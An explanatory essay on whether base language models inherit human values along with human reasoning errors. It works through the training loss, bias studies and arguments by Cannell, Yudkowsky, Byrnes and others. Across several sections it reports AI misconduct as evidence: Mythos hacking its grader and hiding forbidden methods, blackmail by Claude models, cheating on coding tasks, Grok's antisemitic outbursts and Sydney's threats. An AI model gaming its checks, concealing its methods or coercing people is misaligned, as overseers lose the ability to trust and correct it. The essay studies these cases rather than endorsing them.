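# What base models inherit from human text: reasoning errors and values

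## Base models, dispositions and the question of inheritance

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. People wrote most of that text, and a model that predicts it well picks up their grammar, their facts and, as experiments have found, some of their reasoning errors. Some writers argue that if prediction alone can pass on human mistakes, it may pass on human values in the same way. Others answer that a system can predict what people write without sharing any of their leanings. The disagreement matters because developers build AI assistants out of base models, so whatever a model learned from prediction is there before anyone starts to shape the assistant.

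### How developers make a base model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers run the model over a very large corpus and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that actually came next.

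*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of this work for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers pretrained Olmo 3 Base on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then continued text prediction on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, a stage called mid-training, and finished with a shorter run on long documents. The mid-training mix deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces, the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Olmo 3 Base has therefore already been trained on some examples of assistant behaviour, so an experimenter who finds a human-like habit in a base model of this kind cannot simply attribute it to web pages written by people.

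Post-training covers everything that comes afterwards and turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good replies, adjust it towards replies that raters prefer, and often reward it when a result passes an automatic check, such as a correct number or working code. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes the target as helpful, polished, structured text, a much narrower range than the web offers. Post-training is short compared with the earlier stages. It used 45 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, under one per cent of the pretraining total, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). For the larger Olmo model, it took about 9 days, against 47 for all the earlier stages. A base model can do a crude version of the assistant's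 job without post-training. The usual method, described by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) in *The Persona Selection Model*, is to open the prompt with sample conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully and let the model continue the pattern.

### What the training loss rewards

Pretraining minimises a single quantity, the loss. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, write it as the sum, over every position in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

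L = −Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Averaged over the corpus, the loss has two parts. The first is a constant that reflects how unpredictable the text is, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. So the loss is lowest when the probability the model gives each continuation matches how often people write it.

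That formula has no term for truth, and a well-known puzzle shows the consequence. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) told people that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asked how much the ball costs. Many answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

Suppose 100 people answer a question, 70 write "10 cents" and 30 write "5 cents", and each answer counts as one token. A model that assigns probability q to "10 cents", the wrong answer, and 1 − q to "5 cents", the right one, has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

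| Probability the model gives to "10 cents" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest at exactly 0.70. A model that gets the sum right 99 times in 100 has a loss more than five times that minimum, so training pushes it from the correct answer towards the popular one.

Writers differ, though, and the model conditions on everything that came before. Suppose half the pages with the puzzle are forum replies, where 70 in 100 write "10 cents", and half are answer keys, where only 10 in 100 do. A model that cannot tell the two apart does best by giving "10 cents" a probability of 0.4 everywhere, for an average loss of 0.67. A model that can tell them apart lowers the loss to 0.47 by giving it 0.7 on the forum and 0.1 in the answer key. Training on prediction therefore rewards a model for matching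 how often people make the error in each context, rather than for making the error in general.

Base models also make errors that they did not copy from human text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) accept that base models replicate falsehoods in their training text, but show mathematically that a well-fitted model would still make mistakes if that text were free of errors. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, we should expect the base model to invent wrong dates, which no writer ever gave, for at least 20 per cent of birthdays. Anyone who claims that a model got an error from people therefore has to show, at least, that people make the same error.

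Xie and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning instead raises the probability of whatever earns reward, however rarely people write it. If an automatic check accepts only "5 cents", repeated updates push that answer's probability from 0.3 towards 1, even though 70 of the 100 people wrote "10 cents".

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, looked for this divergence in data from real people. They gathered transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and scored each model by the negative log probability it gave to each person's choices, which is the same measure as the training loss. Base models predicted those choices better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison. The differences are small, with average effect sizes from 0.07 to 0.14, below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally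 call small. But they favour base models in three model families, and they are among the largest on reasoning tasks, as we would expect from the bat-and-ball arithmetic.

Base models predict human decisions better than post-trained models in some settings but not others. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared the two on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other games of several rounds. Base models predicted better in 213 comparisons and post-trained models in 22. Post-trained models did better on one-shot games, by about four to one, and on simple lotteries, by about two to one. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people in these simpler settings act more as theory recommends, so a model that leans towards the recommended answer predicts them better.

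### Why prediction reaches beyond facts

A model needs the procedure for multiplication to continue a worked example correctly, because no corpus contains every product. Continuing a story also takes more than memorized text. Marks and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the opening of a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference. This continuation depends on some representation of what David wants and what he would do to get it.

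Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, turn this into a general argument. People had motives when they wrote the training text, so a model that captures those motives will predict the text better. They add that a simple objective need not produce a simple system. Natural selection optimizes only for offspring, yet it produced humans, who can do algebra. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also distinguishes the pressure that shaped a system from what goes on inside it.

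That separation can support opposite conclusions, and much of the later dispute depends on it. One model might give "10 cents" a probability of 0.7 because something inside it takes the same shortcut as a hasty reader, subtracting a dollar from $1.10 and stopping there. Another model might give the same probability because it solves the puzzle correctly and separately estimates how many people will not. Both models have a loss of 0.61, because the loss measures how well the output matches the text, whatever mechanism produced it.

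The idea that word statistics carry more than facts is older than today's models. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) studied GloVe, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Their version used 300 numbers per word and was trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair, for example, flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Instead of reaction times, they measured how similar the words' lists of numbers were. For each flower name, they subtracted its average similarity to the unpleasant words from its average similarity to the pleasant ones, then compared the results with those for insects.

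The flower effect was 1.50, compared with 1.35 in 32 human participants. The effect for European-American over African-American first names was 1.41, compared with 1.17 in people. Caliskan and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable because their "subjects" are words, but every association they tested went in the same direction as in people. In a blog post about the work, Bryson (2017) wrote that AI, like children, can "inherit our prejudices just from word usage".

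"Inherit" is a strong word for what GloVe does, because GloVe doesn't answer questions or make choices. Its word associations also track facts. The strength of the association between 50 occupations and female words correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in those jobs. Nobody could tell from the associations alone whether they reflect who does which work or opinions about who should.

### Knowledge, dispositions and values

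A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations, whereas knowledge is something the model can state. A student who blurts out "10 cents" has the disposition to make the bat-and-ball error, while a psychology textbook contains knowledge of it. Frederick designed the puzzle to measure an "ability or disposition" to resist the first answer that comes to mind.

In a base model, predicting human errors is unusually hard to distinguish from being prone to them. The model generates text by sampling from its own predictions, so the 0.7 probability is both a forecast about people and a tendency of the model. Changing the surrounding text can separate the two. If "10 cents" becomes much less likely once the text looks like the work of a careful author, the model has learned when people make the mistake. If the error persists where careful authors would avoid it,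 the model is prone to the error itself. The difference is clear in games. Shapira and colleagues note that a model that played the theoretically optimal strategy would predict real players badly, because they depart from it systematically.

A model can also encode information that its answers don't reflect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether statements were true, including statements with a "not" in them. The probes succeeded almost perfectly in every model tested. Several base models still answered badly when asked about the negated statements, and post-training fixed this. When models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers worse on average, although the probes could still distinguish the two kinds of text. Finding information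 inside a model is therefore weak evidence of how the model will use it, and a good answer after post-training doesn't necessarily mean that post-training supplied the knowledge.

A value is a disposition to rank outcomes or acts as better or worse and to choose accordingly. Being able to say how others rank them is not enough. Three tests make this definition usable.

1. The model can state the value.
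2. It ranks by the value when nothing in the prompt asks for it.
3. It keeps to that ranking across different wordings, and when keeping to it has a cost.

Honesty towards buyers illustrates these tests. A model passes the test of statement if, when asked, it replies that hiding a car's faulty brakes from a customer is wrong. Any model trained on enough newspaper text can do that, so passing shows that the model knows the norm, not necessarily that it is disposed to follow it. In the unprompted test, the model drafts an advertisement from a mechanic's notes that mention the brakes, and the experimenter checks whether the draft mentions them too. The request says nothing about ethics. To test persistence, the experimenter rephrases the request, changes the car to a boat, and adds that the seller will reject any draft that puts buyers off.

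It is hard to test whether a base model would keep to a value at a loss to itself, because it has no score or income to lose. Experimenters have to write the loss into the text, for instance in a story where a salesman misses his commission by being honest. But the model is then predicting what the salesman would do, and a good result may show only that it has inferred that the character is honest. Any test of values in a base model has this problem.

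### Three views of what prediction transmits

Learning to predict human text might give a model human dispositions, including values, or only knowledge of them. One view is that a model inherits errors and values together, so each human-like mistake in a base model is some evidence that it also inherited human values. A second view is that a model predicts people without becoming like them, so its human-like mistakes are evidence only of good prediction. Marks and colleagues develop a third view, that a base model acquires many characters with differing values, and the prompt or later training selects among them.

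All three are compatible with how the loss is computed and predict that a base model given the puzzle in a careless forum thread will often continue with "10 cents". They differ on what the model does when the surrounding text no longer suggests a careless writer.

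## The view that errors and values are inherited together

Some writers argue that if models picked up unintended quirks from human text, such as giving in to flattery or falling for trick questions, they probably also picked up much else about the people who wrote it, including their values. The most cautious of these writers expect only that this gives later training a favourable starting point, while the boldest say that a model inherits alignment itself, meaning that its conduct fits what people want from it.

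### Minds copied from their output

Jacob Cannell made a sweeping version of this argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to wipe out humanity, had argued that human minds occupy a very small part of the space of possible minds, so an artificial mind would almost certainly fall outside it. Cannell replied that the size of the space is irrelevant because developers use a form of distillation rather than choosing minds at random. Engineers distil one neural network into another by collecting the first network's inputs and outputs and training the second to reproduce them, without needing to look inside the first. Books and web pages are a patchy record of the output of human brains, so developers who train a model on them are, in Cannell's words, "(partially) distilling human minds".

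Cannell argues that a prediction that models would have human-like flaws came true. The models of 2023 could write poems but had trouble multiplying, and they were susceptible to flattery and to priming, in which an earlier cue sways a later answer. People who expected AI minds to be alien had no particular reason to predict any of this.

Some of these flaws are better evidence than others. One commenter on the essay had an early OpenAI model continue a Python session that set a to 3 and b to 5, then swapped them. The model multiplied them correctly, but for a divided by b it wrote 1.0, when the answer is about 1.67. The commenter saw this as the kind of slip an inattentive person makes. But Python doesn't make this slip, so records of real sessions contain no examples for a model to copy. Multiplication errors are similarly weak evidence, since most of the multiplication that people publish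 is correct. Flattery is a better example for Cannell, because human text includes many people who respond warmly to it.

Cannell's argument removes the presumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can, will be misaligned, but on its own it "does not strongly entail that AGI will be aligned by default". Human thought includes plans and judgements about what is better or worse, and a model can take these on to some degree, depending on the text. Likeness to people does not in itself make a system safe: "Of course 'it' is dangerous, for we are dangerous."

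Even if distillation teaches a model to reproduce people's answers in familiar situations, it does not settle what the model will do in new ones. That depends on the model's inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learner to prefer one pattern over another when both fit what it has seen. For example, a child who hears "don't take Anna's pencil" could conclude that pencils are off limits or that other people's things are, and most children conclude the second. Quintin Pope, another critic of Yudkowsky, argues that training on data from people also gives networks inductive biases that are at least somewhat human-like.

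Pope adds that a tendency is easier to train into a model when the text has many examples of people acting on it. Yudkowsky's test case for alignment is an AI that makes a second strawberry, identical to the first down to its cells, without wrecking the world. Nobody has done that, so the text has no examples to imitate, but it has millions of pages on which people keep promises and help strangers. If Pope is right, ordinary decency is easier to train into a model than the strawberry task, even though the task takes far fewer words to describe. Still, "at least somewhat" is compatible with a model that extends "don't take Anna's pencil" as a child would but extends some other norm in a way that no child would.

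### Plans that already contain values

Although a model could in principle copy human thinking without human values, Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that this would be easy, because "much of this cognition implicitly contains plans, human-like value judgements". For example, a shop manager who has to raise profits thinks about suppliers and opening hours, but never works out the cost of burning down the shop across the road. The manager's knowledge of retail explains some of the choice of options to consider, and the manager's values explain the rest, including what is left out. A model that learned planning from records of such managers would learn from lists of options that values had already shaped.

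Violet Hour describes these values as schemas, such as being loyal or a good professional. Virtue affects how people search for actions, but they rarely search for the most virtuous one available. An AI that ran Walmart might similarly follow a schema for good business conduct without maximizing anything.

Violet Hour's rough estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI depends heavily on the expectation that models will resemble people. The estimate multiplies three probabilities: 98 per cent that people will build superhuman AI with goals, 7 per cent that its values would lead to extinction if realized, and 83 per cent that it could realize them. The product is about 6 per cent. Violet Hour warns readers not to take the figures seriously, but the 7 per cent is low largely because of the expected resemblance. If it were 50 per cent, the product would be 41 per cent.

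One commenter agreed that models will have human-like concepts but denied that they will have human-like values. The commenter wrote that octopuses bred and trained to predict internet text would end up far more like us than wild octopuses are, but that it would still be frightening to put them in charge of anything important. Violet Hour shared some of this unease but still expected such octopuses to pick up human ways of choosing between plans.

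I would not lean on the octopuses too hard.

An octopus already gets hungry and would predict text to get food. A base model starts from random numbers, so it has no earlier appetite that predicting text could satisfy. Training might still create one, but Pope thinks it does not. In Pope's view, these models predict text without having prediction as a goal, and they take no creative steps to make the text easier to predict.

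### Alignment as an inheritance

*Alignment By Default?*, an April 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, an organization concerned with AI and philosophy, presents the boldest version of this view. Its central claim is "Alignment is a disposition inherited from the textual corpus". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. The essay accepts this thesis in the abstract but rejects it as a guide to systems that learned their abilities by predicting human text.

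The argument starts from the norms in everyday language. A promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for a response, and an excuse admits a standard while pleading an exception to it. A model that could not track these relations would predict conversation badly. The essay moves by degrees from knowing that a threat differs from a request to having full ideas of what is fair or harmful, and suggests that a model trained on enough text will have absorbed norms along the whole range. This is the weakest step, because a model could understand norms without holding them, as a con artist understands promises. The Cosmos Institute allows that mastering the everyday end "may not automatically install" the deeper commitments, and offers only the possibility that the two ends are continuous.

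The essay says that models "inherit all of us", including our bad conduct. It cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that in testing attacked the program grading its work, and in rare cases reached an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. To the Cosmos Institute, these look like the shortcuts of a desperate professional. The essay also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains a pattern of internal activity associated with desperation. When researchers strengthened the pattern, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test. Anthropic traces such patterns largely to pretraining. This experiment is better evidence than the resemblance alone, because changing the model's internal activity changed its conduct. But the researchers used a finished assistant, so post-training may have helped connect the pattern to blackmail.

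The Cosmos Institute itself raises the objection that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not a saint. It replies that a model able to play both has absorbed the norms that post-training needs to work with. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than the one about an inherited disposition, since post-training could use a model's knowledge of norms even if the model had no disposition to follow them.

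The essay names two findings that would refute it, but both have the same problem. The first is that base models' human-like behaviour does not change when the prompt is framed differently. Any competent predictor of text would change its behaviour with the framing, whatever its dispositions. The second is that post-training aligns an agent trained without human data as easily as it aligns a language model. If the agent were harder to align, that would show that human text helps, but the text could help by supplying knowledge.

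### From observation to behaviour

All these arguments need to explain how reading about conduct leads a model to behave that way. Steven Byrnes gives an explanation in *Foom & Doom 2*, even though he expects future AI to be ruthless by default. When a passage in the training text continues with the letter "a", pretraining makes "a" more probable there, and the model later writes by drawing from those same probabilities. Observations therefore become actions without the model needing any desire to copy.

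Human brains can't turn predictions into speech so directly. A listener predicts sounds, while a speaker sends commands to the mouth and throat, and there is no simple translation between the two. Byrnes argues that people imitate because they want to, and that this desire comes from the brain's own reward signals. People also imitate selectively. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

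Byrnes illustrates the difference with Ahmed, who stands in a queue and gets ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns from this how to get ice cream, and joins the queue only if he already wants some. A base model that has read about many people like Ahmed will continue the next story with someone joining the queue. In Byrnes's account, the wants, habits and beliefs behind people's conduct "come along for the ride", because the conduct depends on them. If a writer's characters return a wallet, admit to breaking a vase and visit a sick neighbour, concern for others connects the three acts. A model with something that works like that concern can predict a fourth act too.

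In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that models that learn by imitation are not ruthless by default, because "the thing they're imitating is non-ruthless humans". His account also implies that a model learns from a cruel writer exactly as it learns from a kind one, in proportion to how much each has written, because it has no equivalent of despising the skateboarder.

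Byrnes thinks that imitation explains about 99 per cent of what language models do competently, and supports this with a partly invented example. Before training, a model might produce a correct answer to a hard proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises that to 0.1 per cent, and all later training raises it to 30 per cent. Pretraining therefore doubles the probability about 156 times and later training about 8 times, so pretraining accounts for 95 per cent of the doublings. However, this example concerns skill rather than values. A base model already writes both honest and dishonest replies easily, so a few doublings are enough to make it favour one over the other. Byrnes also expects heavier later training to erode what the model learned by imitation.

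Byrnes adds two caveats about the imitation. Much of the training text is fiction or raw data, so even a perfect imitation of the text would not match how people behave. Models also do not always generalize as people would. He mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its restraints, and the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made under the name Sydney.

Byrnes's contrast between base models and people is open to dispute. Il Foglio's *What if AI didn't want to destroy us* (2026) draws on Adam Smith, who thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. They build that spectator from the reactions they have seen in others. The article concludes, "Morality is an imitative process", and compares the process to the training of a language model. If Smith was right, people get their values by copying others. But Smith's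 learner already cares what other people think, and Byrnes says a base model lacks that drive.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Base models make reasoning errors that people also make.
2. The best explanation is that the models learned these errors by imitating human text.
3. Imitation does not separate the patterns in text that produce errors from the patterns that produce values.
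4. So a base model with human errors has probably picked up human values too.

Even Cannell's critics accept premise 1. One of them wrote that models trained to predict will often mimic certain human errors, and objected only that this does not make the thinking behind the errors similar. Premise 2 needs more evidence for each error, as the Python slip shows.

The argument depends heavily on the word "imitation", which can mean two things. If it means that a model's output matches what people write, premise 2 is plausible, but matching output does not by itself give the model any of their values. If it means that the model has acquired whatever in people produces the output, premise 3 is plausible, but a human-like error is then much weaker support for premise 2.

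Suppose a model that shares people's dispositions has a 90 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle in a careless forum thread. If a model that merely predicts people well has the same chance, the error is no evidence about which kind of model we have. Now suppose that in a carefully edited textbook the chances are 60 per cent for the first model and 10 per cent for the second. An error there would turn even odds into six to one in favour of shared dispositions. The argument from errors to values therefore depends on errors that appear where a good predictor would be unlikely to make them.

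One solid point in favour of premise 3 is that the training loss treats "10 cents" and "I gave the money back" in the same way, without marking one as a mistake and the other as a kindness. However, a critic of Violet Hour argued that in people the machinery of intelligence is largely separate from the machinery of values. Byrnes makes a similar point, saying that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others taught them to fake empathy better, so people can evidently learn a lot about kindness without becoming kind. Whether a base model can do the same depends on how much learning errors from text differs from learning values from it.

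### How values differ from errors

When someone gets the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong in writing, the wrong answer appears in the text, and a model that writes "10 cents" has made the same mistake. Honesty doesn't appear in any single word, so a reader has to infer it from what someone says and leaves out. The best reply to this objection is the Cosmos Institute's, that people constantly judge things as they write. A forum post that calls taxes dumb contains no moral philosophy, but from millions of such posts a model learns what people praise and blame and how others respond. Hussain and colleagues' point that motives help prediction also supports this reply.

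The reply shows that a model can learn values from text, but not that it adopts them. The base model that had David write Linda a lukewarm reference had inferred their rivalry, but this doesn't mean the model itself wanted the job. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic speaking for himself, argues more cautiously that pretraining on human text makes human-like concepts available, so later training can build an AI's motives out of them. Evolution couldn't do this with genetic fitness, because early creatures had no concept of it that could be turned into a motive. Carlsmith regards how closely AIs resemble humans as an open empirical question, and warns that the resemblance could be bad news, because a human in an AI's position, facing retraining and shutdown, might react badly.

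Values also differ from one writer to the next, while many reasoning errors appear almost everywhere. If 80 of 100 writers condemn tax evasion and 20 boast of it, a model that matches the text will condemn it 80 per cent of the time, which is not how any single writer holds a value. A commenter on *Pretraining on aligned AI data* says that a base model contains a vast array of characters, in roughly the proportions of its training text. On that account, the model inherits the values of a population without holding any one set of them.

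Defenders can answer that people disagree about values less than it seems. People who quarrel over taxes still agree that promises bind and that false accusations are wrong. Errors also vary more than the contrast with values suggests, since many people get the bat-and-ball puzzle right. This reply seems good for the most widely shared norms but doesn't help with contested ones. Smith's account of human morality suggests that people settle on one code because they grow up among particular neighbours, an influence missing from a model trained on text from many communities at once.

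A further worry is that a model might inherit people's good intentions but little of their conduct, because people write down the values they profess far more often than the choices that required a sacrifice. Almost anyone will write that they would hand in a lost wallet, but few write about keeping one. But text also contains court records, memoirs and anonymous confessions, and base models have evidently learned something from them about how people act. The Cosmos Institute cites Shapira and colleagues, who found that base models predicted human moves in multi-round games far better than assistants did. Those moves depend on retaliation and returned favours, which people do more readily than they recommend.

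So the worry fails as a claim about what models can know. It also counts against the hopeful reading of the view, since a model that learned from conduct would have learned our cheating along with our fairness. The behaviour of Mythos fits that, but reinforcement learning could explain it equally well. Byrnes notes reports that models lie and cheat more after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which can reward a shortcut even if no human has taken it.

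Finally, a model can show an error in a single answer, but it has a value only if it acts on that value across many choices. A model that picks the honest option nine times in ten, independently each time, will make 20 honest choices in a row only 12 per cent of the time. It may seem that nothing in next-token prediction would make a model more consistent than that.

The loss rewards consistency because writers are fairly consistent. Imagine a corpus in which each document records 20 choices by one person, and 90 people in 100 are always honest while the other 10 never are. A model that gives honesty a probability of 0.9 at every choice has an average loss of 6.5 per document. A model that infers from the first choice which kind of person the document describes has an average loss of 0.33, and when it generates text, it produces 20 honest choices in a row 90 per cent of the time. Real people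 are less consistent than this, but inferring what kind of person a document describes still lowers the loss. However, the model learns to keep the person constant only within a document, so each new document again has a one in ten chance of describing a liar.

### Errors that fade and preferences that stay

If imitation passes on errors and values together, they should grow or shrink together as models improve. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report some evidence on this in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They gave 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 16 questions that psychologists had used to expose human biases. Ten were about beliefs, such as how to forecast from past data, and had correct answers. The other six were about preferences regarding risk and time.

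In one two-part preference question, people first imagine that they have received $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. Most take the sure money. They then imagine that they have received $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most now gamble. In both parts, the safe option leaves them with $1,500 and the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000, so economists count the switch as irrational. But the switch involves no false belief. It reflects how people feel about gains and losses, so it resembles a value more than an arithmetic mistake does, though it is still very different from honesty or kindness.

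The two kinds of question moved in opposite directions.

| Model | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | older | 1 of 6 preference answers human-like |
| Claude 3 Haiku | newer, small | 3 of 6 preference answers human-like |
| Claude 3 Opus | newer, large | 4 of 6 preference answers human-like |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | older | 2 of 10 belief answers correct |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | newer, small | 5 of 10 belief answers correct |
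| Gemini 1.5 Pro | newer, large | 10 of 10 belief answers correct |

Two further experiments showed the same pattern. When models forecast a series of numbers, the smaller ones exaggerated how long a change would last, as people do, while the larger ones came close to the truth. When models decided how much to invest in a stock from a chart of its price, the larger ones were swayed more than the smaller ones by the visually striking parts of the chart, as people are.

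This is a difficulty for premise 3. A model that answers all ten belief questions correctly no longer shows the errors that were supposed to be evidence of its values, yet its preferences may be more human than those of a model that makes those errors. Someone who hopes that values carry over might welcome a model that loses the mistakes but keeps the preferences. They would then need direct evidence of its values, because they could no longer infer them from its mistakes.

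The results are limited evidence about pretraining because Bini and colleagues tested finished assistants, now several generations old, rather than base models. They suspect that training on human feedback made the preferences more human-like. For beliefs, they suggest that larger models have the data and computing power to find the statistically correct answer. Better prediction alone would not produce that result, since the better a model predicts error-prone writers, the more faithfully it should reproduce their errors. Either later training removed the errors, or the larger models treated the questions as exam questions, which people who publish answers usually get right. Meta releases the base models behind its Llama assistants, so researchers could ask those models the same 16 questions to find out whether the split between beliefs and preferences exists before post-training.

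## The view that models predict people without becoming like them

The argument from errors to values assumes that a model which makes human mistakes has become like us in some way. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that a model is trained to predict human mistakes, and can do so without being prone to them.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

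Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. He imagines a web page on which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A person can write "8633, 89, 97" after one multiplication, but a model that has read only "8633" must find the factors to predict the rest, which is harder. Yudkowsky grants that no GPT will manage this for large primes, but his argument doesn't require one to.

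Hash functions make the gap much wider. A hash function turns any text into a scrambled string, and it is quick to run forwards but impractical to run backwards. Suppose a page lists hashes, each followed by the random eight-letter password that produced it. The writer started with the password and computed the hash, but the model has to predict the password from the hash. If it can't undo the function, it has to spread its probability over all 26⁸ passwords, about 209 billion, for a loss of about 26 nats per password. A model that could undo the function would have a loss near zero. So a model can keep lowering its loss by improving well beyond anything the writer could do.

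Hashes also show how prediction differs from imitation. A forger faking such a page would pick passwords, compute their hashes and write each pair down in the right order. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a language model will instead write a random hash and then an unrelated password, because producing matching pairs barely improves its training score unless it can also guess the password.

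Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary text. A scientist writes a results section by running the experiment and reporting what happened, whereas a model has to predict the outcome. A songwriter can spend an hour on a rap battle, but a model must predict each word in a fixed number of steps. Someone asked to make up random words might say, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Saying "mongo" takes no effort, but a mind would have to know an extraordinary amount about the speaker to give it a 20 per cent chance beforehand.

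Yudkowsky concludes from this that the training task is different from being a person and harder, so it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as people do. Similarly, people who chip flint into a handaxe can predict how the stone will break without resembling it.

*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* provides direct evidence, from a like-for-like comparison on internet text, that being human is not enough for this task. But a better score doesn't show how the models make their predictions. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post complained that its title is about what GPTs are, while its argument establishes only what they are trained to do. Yudkowsky later explained that the post was meant to counter the belief that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than people. Its examples refute that belief, but they give much less support to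 the claim about how models think, which is the claim relevant to errors and values.

### Errors as a performance

Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows you well enough to guess which mistakes you will make. She can play you on stage, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as you are. Similarly, a sober actor can play a drunk, probably better than a drunk actor could. On this reading, a base model that continues a careless forum thread with "10 cents" has predicted that this writer would get the puzzle wrong.

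The difference between predicting a person's mistake and making it is less clear when the puzzle is new. Say a racket and a shuttlecock cost $2.30 together, and the racket costs $2 more than the shuttlecock. The hasty answer for the shuttlecock's price is 30 cents, and the correct one is 15. If nobody has published this version, the model can't recall the popular wrong answer and has to derive it. The obvious way is to subtract $2 from $2.30, as a hasty person does.

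So even a model that only predicts people needs their faulty shortcut. If it is like the actress, it also has the correct method and uses the surrounding text to decide which answer to write. But a model too weak to solve the puzzle has only the shortcut.

Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) is a dialogue about this view between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. The shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, is a nickname for whatever lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner. Doomimir says that predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk, and that being drunk "would just get in the way". He adds that predicting nice people isn't the same as being nice.

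Simplicia asks why the same reasoning wouldn't show that a model can predict the answers to sums without doing arithmetic. She describes a small network that learned addition in which totals wrap around, like hours on a clock. Researchers trained it on only some of the possible sums, then examined its workings and found that it placed the numbers on a circle and added them using trigonometry. This method also worked on sums it had never seen. Doomimir replies that arithmetic is only knowledge, but being drunk involves more than knowing how drunks talk.

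Reasoning errors seem more like arithmetic, which a model can actually do, than like drunkenness, which it can only portray. A mental shortcut is a procedure, and a model that follows it to get "30 cents" has done what a hasty person does. Kindness is harder to classify because it involves both working out what someone needs, which is also a procedure, and wanting them to have it. A model could therefore inherit our errors but only portray our kindness, so we can't infer that it has inherited the kindness from the fact that it makes the errors.

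### Knowing human values and being directed by them

Davis's earlier dialogue, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), is about values. Simplicia produces a transcript in which GPT-4 agrees to let its user shut it down and change its goals. Doomimir objects, "The genie knows, but doesn't care." With a different prompt, he says, the model would claim to be a cat or a rock. He compares it to a captured alien whom a director forces to act in a play. The director can't predict whether she will rebel after the show from the fact that the script makes her character obedient.

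Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote them as saying that many possible goals could lead an AI "to enjoy role-playing niceness in some situations", and that these goals lead to very different behavior in others. The supplement lists incidents as evidence of "alien drives". They include blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on coding tasks by its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and antisemitic outbursts by xAI's Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler".

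Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person. They also think the point about role-play could be raised against anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

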